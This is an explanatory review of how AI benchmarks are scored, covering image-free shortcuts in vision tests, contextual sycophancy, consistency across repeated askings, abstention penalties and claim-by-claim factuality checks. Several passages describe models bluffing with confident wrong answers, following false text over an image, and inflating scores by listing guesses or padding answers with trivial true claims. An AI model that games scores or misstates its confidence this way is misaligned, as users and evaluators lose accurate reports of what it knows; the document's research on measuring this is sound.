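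They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot read images, on 100,000 public questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore not evidence that a model can read X-rays. However, the result doesn't show that the other models relied on the same patterns in the questions and answers, because they had not had this training. The radiologists had not had it either.

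### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that don't need the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with silently leaving the image out. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks in the table when told to guess. Silent removal gave the higher score in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subject categories, guessing gave the higher score in five, and the scores were tied in two.

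Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model behaving as if it can see the image uses patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. This is possible, but their guessing prompt also asked the model to write out its reasons, and they tested only one model this way. We can be more confident that a control based on guessing can miss questions the model can answer without the image.

### Removing the questions that don't need the image

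Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. Each model under comparison takes the test without images, the tester deletes every question that any of them answered correctly, and the models then answer the remaining questions with images. The filter removed 75% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 77% in MicroVQA. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two.

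The filter also deletes many good questions. If three models guess independently on a question with five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With four options, it is 58%. So about half the questions would disappear even if the text contained no clues. Running each model several times and deleting only the questions it answers correctly more often than chance would keep more of the good questions.

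The remaining questions are also unusually hard, because the filter keeps those that the models answered incorrectly without the images. A model that ignored the images and repeated those answers would score zero. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend the filtered scores only for ranking the models used in the filtering.

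### Changing the image and keeping the question

Another approach is to change the image so that the correct answer changes too. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is an early example, with 165 original images and 181 edited by experts. Its 1,129 yes-or-no questions include 178 without an image. In one case, GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model that read images, was asked without a map which state is farthest north, and it answered correctly. When given a map on which Delaware and Arizona had swapped places, it gave the same answer, which was now wrong.

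The main score counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the image. GPT-4V got 67.6% of individual answers right but only 31.4% of questions right across all versions. Random guessing scored 15.6% on the stricter measure. Of the 14 other models, only Claude 3 scored higher than that, at 21.8%. These models are long out of date, but the scoring method is still useful because it gives little credit for answers that ignore the image.

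Guan and colleagues also tried to diagnose the errors. If a model answers correctly for the original image and then gives the same answer for the edited one, they attribute the error to its prior knowledge and call it a "language hallucination". If it gives a different wrong answer, they call the error a "visual illusion". This rule is unreliable for yes-or-no questions. When an edit changes the correct answer from yes to no, the only wrong answer is yes, so a model that misread the edited image gives the same answer as one that didn't use it. More answer options would help, as in FREAK's multiple-choice questions.

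### Putting false text beside the image

People often give a model an image together with a caption or a web page. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tests what happens when the text is wrong, and calls the tendency to follow the false text *contextual sycophancy*. Half of its 998 cases use AI-generated pictures of odd scenes, and half use ordinary photographs. For each odd picture, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question and a false sentence supporting the common-sense answer.

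| Model | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy, image and false sentence | Answers that followed the false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 29.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 14.2% |

GPT-5.1 nearly always answered according to the sentence, even though the prompt told it to prioritize the image. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell, from 64.0% to 39.1%. Poor image recognition doesn't explain the errors, because accuracy rose to 84.2% when GPT-5.1 first described the odd picture without being given the sentence and a second call then compared the description with the sentence.

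Oddly, the other five models did better with a false sentence than with none. One likely reason is that only the prompt with the sentence included an instruction to trust the image. The sentence may also have indicated which detail mattered. The change in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the false sentence's effect, because the prompts differ in more than that sentence. The last column is more informative.

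The result for GPT-5.1 also depends on the source of the text. When GPT-4o rewrote the sentences for 100 of the odd pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with the false ones. The original true sentences are also suspect. Adding them lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 26.3% to 17.8%, whereas it scored 93.0% with GPT-4o's true sentences. Lai and Huang acknowledge that people have not yet checked the true sentences. Their experiment is good evidence that text can override an image, but 7.9% is not a typical score.

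### Isolating errors of reasoning

A model that uses the image can still reason badly about it. In *MIRAGE*, Dong, Ni and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for such errors. Despite its name, the benchmark is unrelated to Asadi and colleagues' work. They began with about 18,000 questions on subjects such as geometry, arithmetic and science. Three open models described each image, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3, checked the descriptions. Dong and colleagues kept questions for which the descriptions were consistently accurate but the models often reasoned incorrectly. After they balanced the subjects, 1,329 questions remained.

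Dong and colleagues score the final answer, the overlap between the model's steps and a reference solution, and the overall quality of the reasoning, as rated by several judges. OpenAI's o1 had the highest accuracy, 49.7%, but Gemini 2 Flash Thinking matched the reference steps better, with an F1 of 51.5% against o1's 41.3%. They think o1 scored lower on steps because it wrote shorter summaries of its reasoning, so the step score partly measures how much a model writes down.

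In the Qwen2.5-VL family, logical errors affected 78.9% of questions for the smallest model and 47.7% for the largest. Spatial errors fell much less, from 36.7% to 29.2%. Dong and colleagues also corrected the reasoning by hand for about a tenth of the commonly missed questions and asked the models to answer again. GPT-4o's accuracy on these rose from 12.1% to 68.5%. Much of that gain is unsurprising, since the corrected reasoning nearly gives away the answer.

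The filter does not fully separate reasoning from perception. A description can be accurate without mentioning the angle or label on which the question depends, and DeepSeek-V3 takes only text as input, so it could not compare the descriptions with the images. The filter also used three open models, so its results are weak evidence of whether o1 perceived the same images correctly. Some of the persistent spatial errors may therefore be errors of perception.

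### Errors behind correct answers

Huang and colleagues looked for errors in the written reasoning of 14 models on the 1,340 questions of MM-THEBench, some of which come from HallusionBench. They found errors in the written reasoning for fewer than 15% of correct answers and more than 30% of incorrect ones. Reasoning errors were much more common when the answer was wrong, while perception errors alone were less strongly linked to wrong answers. *Do You See Me* (2025) found that models sometimes answer a reasoning question correctly but fail a matching question about what the image shows. Final-answer accuracy therefore misses many perception errors.

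Two features of MM-THEBench make its error rates approximate. The judge compares the reasoning with reference steps, without access to the image. The internal reasoning of GPT-5, o3 and the Gemini models is hidden, so Huang and colleagues asked for step-by-step explanations instead, which may differ from how the models reached their answers.

It is also unclear whether longer reasoning makes models lose track of the image. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it does, and that models pay less attention to the image as their reasoning grows. But in MM-THEBench, across the five models reported, the correlation between reasoning length and errors was at most 0.13 for perception errors and 0.23 for reasoning errors. Even these weak correlations may arise because harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more errors.

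### Getting easy questions right every time

A single correct answer may also be luck. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. The test has 544 questions, 316 of them with images, in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout.

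Each model answers every question six times. If *c* of the six answers are correct, the two scores for that question are:

single-try accuracy = *c* / 6

consistency = chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct = C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. A family's consistency score is the product of the scores for its four questions, so it estimates the chance of getting 16 answers right, four per question. Suppose a model makes one mistake in the 24 answers for a family, six per question. Its single-try accuracy is 96%, but the question with the mistake scores C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, so the family scores 33%.

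| Model | Single-try accuracy | Family consistency | Consistency, maths and symbols | Consistency, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

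Part of the gap is arithmetic. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, a single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give about 70% consistency (0.978¹⁶). It scored 92.4% because its errors were concentrated in a few questions it nearly always got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

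People find the questions easy but still make mistakes. Four people answered each original question, and they were right 90.8% of the time. Someone who made random errors at that rate would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues didn't test people on repeated attempts or variants, so the consistency scores don't show that models are less reliable than people. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, which makes failures more common than in everyday use.

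Claude Fable 5.2 labelled the causes of a sample of wrong answers and attributed 73% of them to visual perception. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). Gemini 4 Carbon labelled the same answers and attributed 72% to visual perception. Since 58% of the questions have images, perception would account for a large share even if models handled images and text equally well. The labels are also weaker evidence than an experiment that removed or changed the image.

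The effect of extra reasoning doesn't depend on those labels and supports the same conclusion. Setting Gemini 4 Carbon to low reasoning effort cut its consistency by 42.4 points on maths and symbols but by only 3.1 points on vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in models on 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people.

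## Scoring short factual questions when a model may decline to answer

A test that only marks answers right or wrong gives an abstention the same zero as an invented answer. Researchers have developed ways to score abstentions mainly on tests of short factual questions, where a scorer only needs to compare the reply with a name, date or number. Most of these tests are text-only, and researchers have reused their scoring for tests with images.

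### Three grades instead of two

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. One person wrote each question and answer, a second answered it independently, and the question was kept only if their answers agreed. At least one of four OpenAI models also had to answer each question wrongly, so the questions are hard by design.

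A judge compares each reply with the reference answer and gives one of three grades:

- **Correct:** the reply contains the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- **Incorrect:** the reply contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges.
- **Not attempted:** the reply leaves out some or all of the reference answer but doesn't contradict it.

One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is graded "incorrect", while a reply that tells the user to look it up online is graded "not attempted".

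Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the judge on two. They also had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and they estimated from the results that about 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty.

### Accuracy, attempted accuracy and F1

If a model gets *c* questions correct and *i* incorrect, and doesn't attempt *n*, the usual scores are:

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *i* + *n*)

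attempted accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

hedging rate = *n* / (*c* + *i* + *n*)

F1 = harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

FACTS Parametric, the part of Google's FACTS suite that tests memory, reports all four. Cheng and colleagues began with questions that many users had shown interest in and that could be answered from Wikipedia. They kept those that five open-weight models all got wrong, and three people checked each one, which left 2,104 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades every reply three times, and a mixed panel of judges gave the same ranking.

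| | Accuracy | Attempted accuracy | Hedging rate | F1 | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0% | 58.2% | 1.9% | 57.6% | About 41% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 64.3% | 13.3% | 59.7% | About 31% |

The last column follows from the others. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 gave about one fewer right answer than o3 and ten fewer wrong ones. GPT-5 is therefore the better model if a wrong answer does more than about an eighth as much harm as a right answer does good. However, the FACTS leaderboard ranks models by accuracy, which puts o3 ahead.

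F1 puts GPT-5 ahead, but it can also hide large differences. Two models tested on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA had almost the same F1:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 28.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more than four times as many wrong answers. The F1 scores alone make the models look interchangeable, so anyone choosing between them needs the three counts as well.

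### Cleaning the questions and the answer key

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions to produce a cleaned-up version, *SimpleQA Verified*. The original was repetitive, with 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled each other, balanced the topics and types of answer, and dropped questions on which reliable sources disagreed. They also removed 809 questions because the websites that supported the answers had opted out of some AI companies' use of their content.

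Cleaning made the test easier, so the final version favours questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly, to make it harder again. This may have skewed the comparison between models. GPT-4o's F1 was 3.5 points lower than on the original benchmark, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost 4.0 and 4.4 points. Most other models changed by less than two points. But scores for the Gemini 2.5 models, the successors to Gemini 2.0 Flash, also barely changed, so being related to one of the three models doesn't always lower a score.

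To find replies that confused the judge, Haas and colleagues had it grade each reply ten times and read those on which the grades differed most. They then changed two rules:

- **Numbers.** One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the reference answer is 8,282. The old judge marked 8,333 incorrect. The new answer key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding such ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same questions.
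- **Lists of guesses.** A reply that offers several possible answers without settling on one used to be incorrect, and now counts as not attempted.

The second change stops a model from earning credit by listing every plausible answer. But it also means some replies with false suggestions no longer count as errors, which matters when a score penalises errors but not abstentions.

### When guessing pays

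Plain accuracy gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including an abstention. If a model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly, a guess earns *p* points on average, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs *q* points. The average value of a guess is

*p* − *q*(1 − *p*)

which is positive when *p* is greater than *q* / (1 + *q*). If the penalty equals the reward (*q* = 1), guessing pays above 50% confidence. To make it pay only above a chosen threshold *t*, the tester sets the penalty to *t* / (1 − *t*). A 75% threshold needs a penalty of three points, and a 90% threshold needs nine. Wei and colleagues used the nine-point penalty as an example, and none of the models they tested would have scored above zero with it.

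F1 rewards guessing more than it seems to. Wei and colleagues show that a model can always raise its expected F1 by answering when it is more than 50% sure, a flaw they credit to Adam Kalai. Their formula implies a lower threshold than that. Turning an abstention into an attempt adds one to the denominator whether the answer is right or wrong, and a right answer adds two to the numerator. If *D* is the denominator before the attempt, the expected F1 afterwards is

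(2*c* + 2*p*) / (*D* + 1)

This is higher than the old score, 2*c* / *D*, when *p* is greater than *c* / *D*, which is half the old F1. A model with an F1 of 28% therefore gains from any guess with more than a 14% chance of being right.

| Score | Guessing pays when the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 |
| F1 | Half the model's current F1 |
| Equal reward and penalty | 50% |
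| Penalty of *t* / (1 − *t*) | *t* |
| Attempted accuracy | The model's current attempted accuracy |

Attempted accuracy has the opposite problem. A model can score 100% by answering one question it is sure of and declining the rest.

### Subtracting the wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a correct one. The benchmark, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than being wrong. The judge can mark an answer partially correct if it is accurate but not detailed enough. For example, one question requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct.

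The two main scores are:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly among those it doesn't get right. Because the denominator leaves out correct answers, the rate is not the share of the model's answers that are false.

The current version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 first at its maximum effort setting, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference between these figures means that it answered about 12% of questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21% of questions correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 12 / 21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between 51% and 63%.

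LFM3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, has a hallucination rate of 8%, one of the lowest on the page. This means it answered at most about 8% of all questions wrong, but the rate does not measure how many it answered correctly. A model with the same rate that answered 10% of questions correctly would get about 7% wrong and decline or only partly answer the other 83%. Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is seven times as high, but it gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with at most about eight for LFM3-1.7B.

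A model can raise its hallucination rate by learning more. Suppose it gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its rate is 10 / (10 + 40), or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, it still gives 10 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 10 / (10 + 20), or 33%.

The same problem appears in the 2025 results. The wrong-answer figures in this table, and the net scores for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

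| | Correct | Hallucination rate | Incorrect | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | About −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | About −6 |

In the launch results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate but gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score. Claude Fable 5.2 now has a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus had then, but it gives fewer than half as many wrong answers. Its results come from a later version of the test, which dropped questions that were too easy for current models.

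The net score is a better summary, but it also has a weakness. A model that declined every question would score zero, and Jackson and colleagues note that this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. In practice, even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

The ranking also depends on the size of the penalty. If each wrong answer subtracted nine points instead of one, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about −29, below a model that answered nothing. Gemini 4 Carbon, whose hallucination rate is 4%, would score higher than Claude Fable 5.2 if it got at least 15% of the questions right. Someone looking up drug doses might want the larger penalty. However, the models answered without being told of such a penalty, and they might have declined more questions if they had been.

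### Does scoring teach models to bluff?

Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary scoring helps to cause hallucinations. As *I-CALM* (2026) summarises their argument, statistical pressures in the initial training on text produce some errors, and later training and testing then discourage models from admitting doubt. Most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among widely cited tests that score answers this way. On such a test, a model that always guesses will rank higher than one that knows the same things but sometimes abstains, so developers who want high scores have a reason to train models to guess.

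Kalai and colleagues therefore want mainstream benchmarks to penalise wrong answers and to state the confidence threshold in the instructions. They think a separate hallucination test would do less, because developers would still optimise for the better-known benchmarks.

The arithmetic is right, but the effect on models is harder to establish. In Wei and colleagues' 2024 results, Claude 3 Sonnet declined 75% of the SimpleQA questions, while GPT-4o declined 1%. The companies behind the two models reported scores on much the same accuracy-based benchmarks, so those benchmarks can't be the only influence on how often a model declines, and developers evidently had room to make their models more cautious.

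A stronger objection is that a penalty helps only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Wei and colleagues prompted models to state their confidence as a percentage and found that they consistently overstated it. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on questions it gets right only 60% of the time. With a 90% threshold and the matching nine-point penalty, it would still answer, so the penalty would expose its overconfidence without correcting it. The model would lose three points per question on average (0.6 − 9 × 0.4).

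The 2025 results from AA-Omniscience support this objection. The prompt told GPT-5 to answer only if confident, but it still gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, so instructions at test time were clearly not enough. Kalai and colleagues' claim could still be true, because it is about what models learn when developers optimise for a score over a long period. Testing it would require training otherwise identical models for different scores.

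Training with penalties can also fail if a model learns to decline every question, because all its attempts then earn the same score and a training method that compares attempts has nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse and proposes a repair. Anyone who reports a lower hallucination rate after such training should therefore report accuracy too.

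### Adding a search tool

All of these scores are meant for models that answer from memory. With search and other tools, models get nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified, so Haas and colleagues recommend it only for testing memory.

FACTS Search uses questions that are harder to look up. Many of its 1,884 questions take several steps to answer. For example, a question might ask for the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse instead of John Lennon's birthplace. People wrote 328 of the questions, and Cheng and colleagues generated the rest from Wikipedia and Google's database of facts. Cheng and colleagues removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Every model uses the same search engine, Brave, so that no model scores higher just because it has a better search engine.

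| | Accuracy, memory only | Hedging rate, memory only | Accuracy, with search | Hedging rate, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 4.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 14.0% | 73.2% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 63.9% | 12.6% |

The memory columns come from FACTS Parametric, which has different questions, so the differences between memory and search scores don't measure how much search helped each model. The order of the models is more informative. GPT-5 mini was far behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on memory but slightly ahead of it with search, so a memory test is a poor guide to how often a model will be wrong in an app that searches the web. The comparison may be a little unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro because Cheng and colleagues used Gemini models to filter out easy questions, although Gemini 3 Pro still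 came first.

Even with search, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest attempted accuracy at 89.7%, so about one in ten of its attempts was wrong. FACTS Search scores only the final answer, so it tests factuality and not grounding. A model that answered correctly from its training data without using the search results would get full marks.

### When every answer offered about an image is wrong

Multiple-choice tests normally include a right answer, so they can't show whether a model would reject a set of wrong ones. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with HumbleBench, a set of 22,831 questions about the objects, relations and attributes in photographs. Each question has five options, the last being "None of the above". GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions from labels for each image, and people deleted 45% of its drafts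 and corrected another 11%.

GLM-4.1V-Thinking scored highest of the 19 models, at 73.5%, followed by Qwen2.5-VL at 72.2%. Tong and colleagues then removed the right answer from every question that had one, so that "None of the above" was always the correct choice. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell to 28.9% and GLM-4.1V-Thinking's to 0.06%. GLM-4.1V-Thinking almost never rejected the options, so nearly all of its original score must have come from questions that offered a right answer.

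Another version replaced every photograph with random noise. Qwen2.5-VL then chose "None of the above" 90.5% of the time. It usually rejected the options when the image showed nothing, but not when the image showed something close to one of them. For a photograph of a loaf of bread on a table, it chose an option saying there was one sandwich. Other models did poorly even with noise. InternVL3, which scored 70.2% on the ordinary questions, chose correctly for only 37.8% of the noise images.

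A model that always chose "None of the above" would score 100% on both of these versions. Cambrian had the highest score when the right answer was missing (60.7%) but the lowest on the ordinary questions (55.6%), so it may have chosen "None of the above" too readily. Reports need to give the results with and without a right answer together, for the same reason that POPE scores need the share of yes answers beside them.

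Choosing "None of the above" also differs from abstaining because it asserts that the other four options are wrong, which can be false. HumbleBench has no option for indicating that an object is too blurred to identify. The tested models are also small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

### Short knowledge questions about images

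*SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies SimpleQA's approach to images, using short factual questions about pictures and a language model as the judge. Its 2,025 questions, in English and Chinese, cover subjects such as buildings, people, art and events.

SimpleVQA also has simpler, "atomic" questions, which help separate errors of perception from errors of knowledge. If a model can't name a building in a photograph, its failure to name the architect is weak evidence that it doesn't know who designed the building. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) uses the 1,007 English atomic questions to test recognition and the 1,007 original ones to test knowledge. *VisualSimpleQA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also scores the visual and language parts separately. GPT-4o got just over 60% of its questions right, and just over 30% of a harder subset.

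WorldVQA is a newer test of whether models can name what they see, with 1,874 questions in English. It is strict about detail. *ReVision* (2026) describes its grading rules, under which "terraces" is wrong if the picture shows the Longji terraces in China. Tests differ widely in how they treat an answer like this, which is true but too vague:

| Test | Grade for a true but vague answer |
|---|---|
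| SimpleQA | Not attempted |
| AA-Omniscience | Partially correct |
| VisualSimpleQA | Incorrect |
| WorldVQA | Incorrect |

The same cautious reply can therefore count as an abstention in one test and an error in another. WorldVQA's share of incorrect answers overstates how often models hallucinate, because it includes answers like "terraces" that the picture supports. Although WorldVQA labels abstentions separately from errors, it gives a point only for a correct answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

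Papers that use WorldVQA don't all use the same judge either. *ReVision* uses gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, while *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* uses GPT-6 Luna. A small difference between the two papers' scores could come from the judges.

### Answers that change between askings

Wei and colleagues also repeated their questions, as Kelly and colleagues did, asking models each SimpleQA question 100 times and looking at the most common answer. The more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely it was to be right. For OpenAI's o1-preview, frequency roughly matched accuracy, so answers it gave 70% of the time were right about 70% of the time. The frequency of an answer can therefore indicate how far to trust it, even when the model's stated confidence is too high.

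Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested whether consumer chatbots change their answers by putting 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. It published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* on this work in October 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People graded the replies for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

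Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Chatbots also repeatedly presented old policies or figures as current, or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

These results suggest that changing answers were a smaller problem than outdated or incomplete ones on these questions. But 22 questions are too few to estimate how often either happens in general use. Asking once a day also can't show whether an answer changed by chance, because the chatbot was updated, or because the information it found online changed. Asking each question many times on the same day would help to separate chance from the other two causes.

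## Checking long text answers claim by claim

A short factual answer is usually right or wrong as a whole, but a biography or report can contain dozens of statements, most of them true. To score a long answer, testers usually split it into claims and check each one against the web, an encyclopedia or a document the user supplied.

### One biography, step by step

Suppose a user asks about the physicist Marie Curie and a model writes:

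> Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw and later moved to Paris. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and won the chemistry prize in 1910. She also taught physics at a teacher-training school in Sèvres. Her life is an inspiration.

A typical test scores this answer in six steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, so the first sentence becomes two.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "She" becomes "Marie Curie", and "the chemistry prize" becomes "the Nobel Prize in Chemistry".
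3. It drops anything that nobody could check, such as the remark about inspiration.
4. The scorer looks for evidence about each remaining claim.
5. A judge compares each claim with the evidence and labels it.
6. A formula turns the labels into a score.

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw | Supported |
| Marie Curie moved to Paris | Supported |
| Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | Supported |
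| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910 | Not supported (it was 1911) |
| Marie Curie taught physics at a teacher-training school in Sèvres | Supported |

### The formulas of FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 to score biographies, with Wikipedia as the reference. The score for one answer is

FActScore = supported claims ÷ all claims

and a model's score is the average over the answers in which it doesn't decline. The Curie answer scores 4/5, or 80%. ChatGPT averaged 58% in the original study.

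Like CHAIR, this formula rewards saying less, so an answer consisting only of "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw" would score 100%. *Long-form factuality in large language models*, a 2024 paper from Google DeepMind, therefore added a measure of recall. Its scorer, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), looks for evidence with Google searches, and its formula assumes that the user wants *K* supported facts. If an answer has *S* supported claims and *N* unsupported ones, then

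precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

recall at *K* = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*

F1 at *K* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with no supported claims scores zero. If *K* is 10, the Curie answer has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4, so its F1 is 0.53. The one-sentence answer scores 0.18. But if *K* is 1, the one-sentence answer scores higher, at 1.0 against 0.89. The tester's choice of *K* therefore determines how much a model can improve its score by writing more. The 2024 paper used *K* values of 64 and 178, which favour very long answers.

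### Where the steps go wrong

The number of claims depends on how finely the splitter divides the text. It could turn the sentence about the physics prize into four claims: Curie won a Nobel Prize, it was in physics, it was the 1903 prize, and she shared it. The same answer would then have seven supported claims out of eight and score 87.5% instead of 80%, so scores from tests with different splitters are not comparable.

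Splitting an answer into claims can also remove an error. Suppose an answer states that Curie won the 1911 chemistry prize for her work on X-ray ambulances. A splitter might produce "Curie won the 1911 chemistry prize" and "Curie worked on X-ray ambulances". Both claims are true, but the original statement is false because she worked on the ambulances later, during the First World War. A careless splitter might also introduce an error by extracting "Curie discovered X-rays" from the sentence "People often credit Curie with discovering X-rays, but Wilhelm Röntgen did". The model would then be marked wrong for a claim that its answer denied.

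Code is especially easy to misjudge out of context. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, found that a web search for a single function call could wrongly suggest the function didn't exist, even though the model had defined it elsewhere in the same conversation. They now give the judge the whole answer when they test code.

The search for evidence causes other mistakes. SAFE runs five searches for each claim but reads only the result snippets. If a long article mentions Curie's job in Sèvres halfway down, the snippet may leave it out, and SAFE may mark a true claim as unsupported. A loosely worded snippet can also make a false claim look right. Fan and colleagues expect both problems to be worse for niche or technical claims, where the evidence may be in a table or footnote.

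A model can also raise its score by padding an answer with trivial true claims. If the Curie answer added that she was a person, was a woman, lived in Europe, had a job and knew other scientists, its FActScore would rise from 80% to 90%. Its F1 at 10 would rise from 0.53 to 0.90, so adding recall to the formula increases the gain from padding until the answer reaches *K* supported claims. SAFE discards claims irrelevant to the question, but that may not help here, since "Curie lived in Europe" is relevant to a biography. A rubric would be a better defence because it lists the facts that matter before the model answers.

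### Scoring against a supplied document

Finding evidence is easier when the user supplies the source. FACTS Grounding, the part of Google's FACTS suite that covers this case, gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens on a subject such as finance, medicine or law. The prompt asks the model to summarise the document, answer a question about it or rewrite part of it, using only what the document contains.

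An answer passes only if the document supports all of its claims. This rule is much stricter than FActScore's average, especially for long answers.

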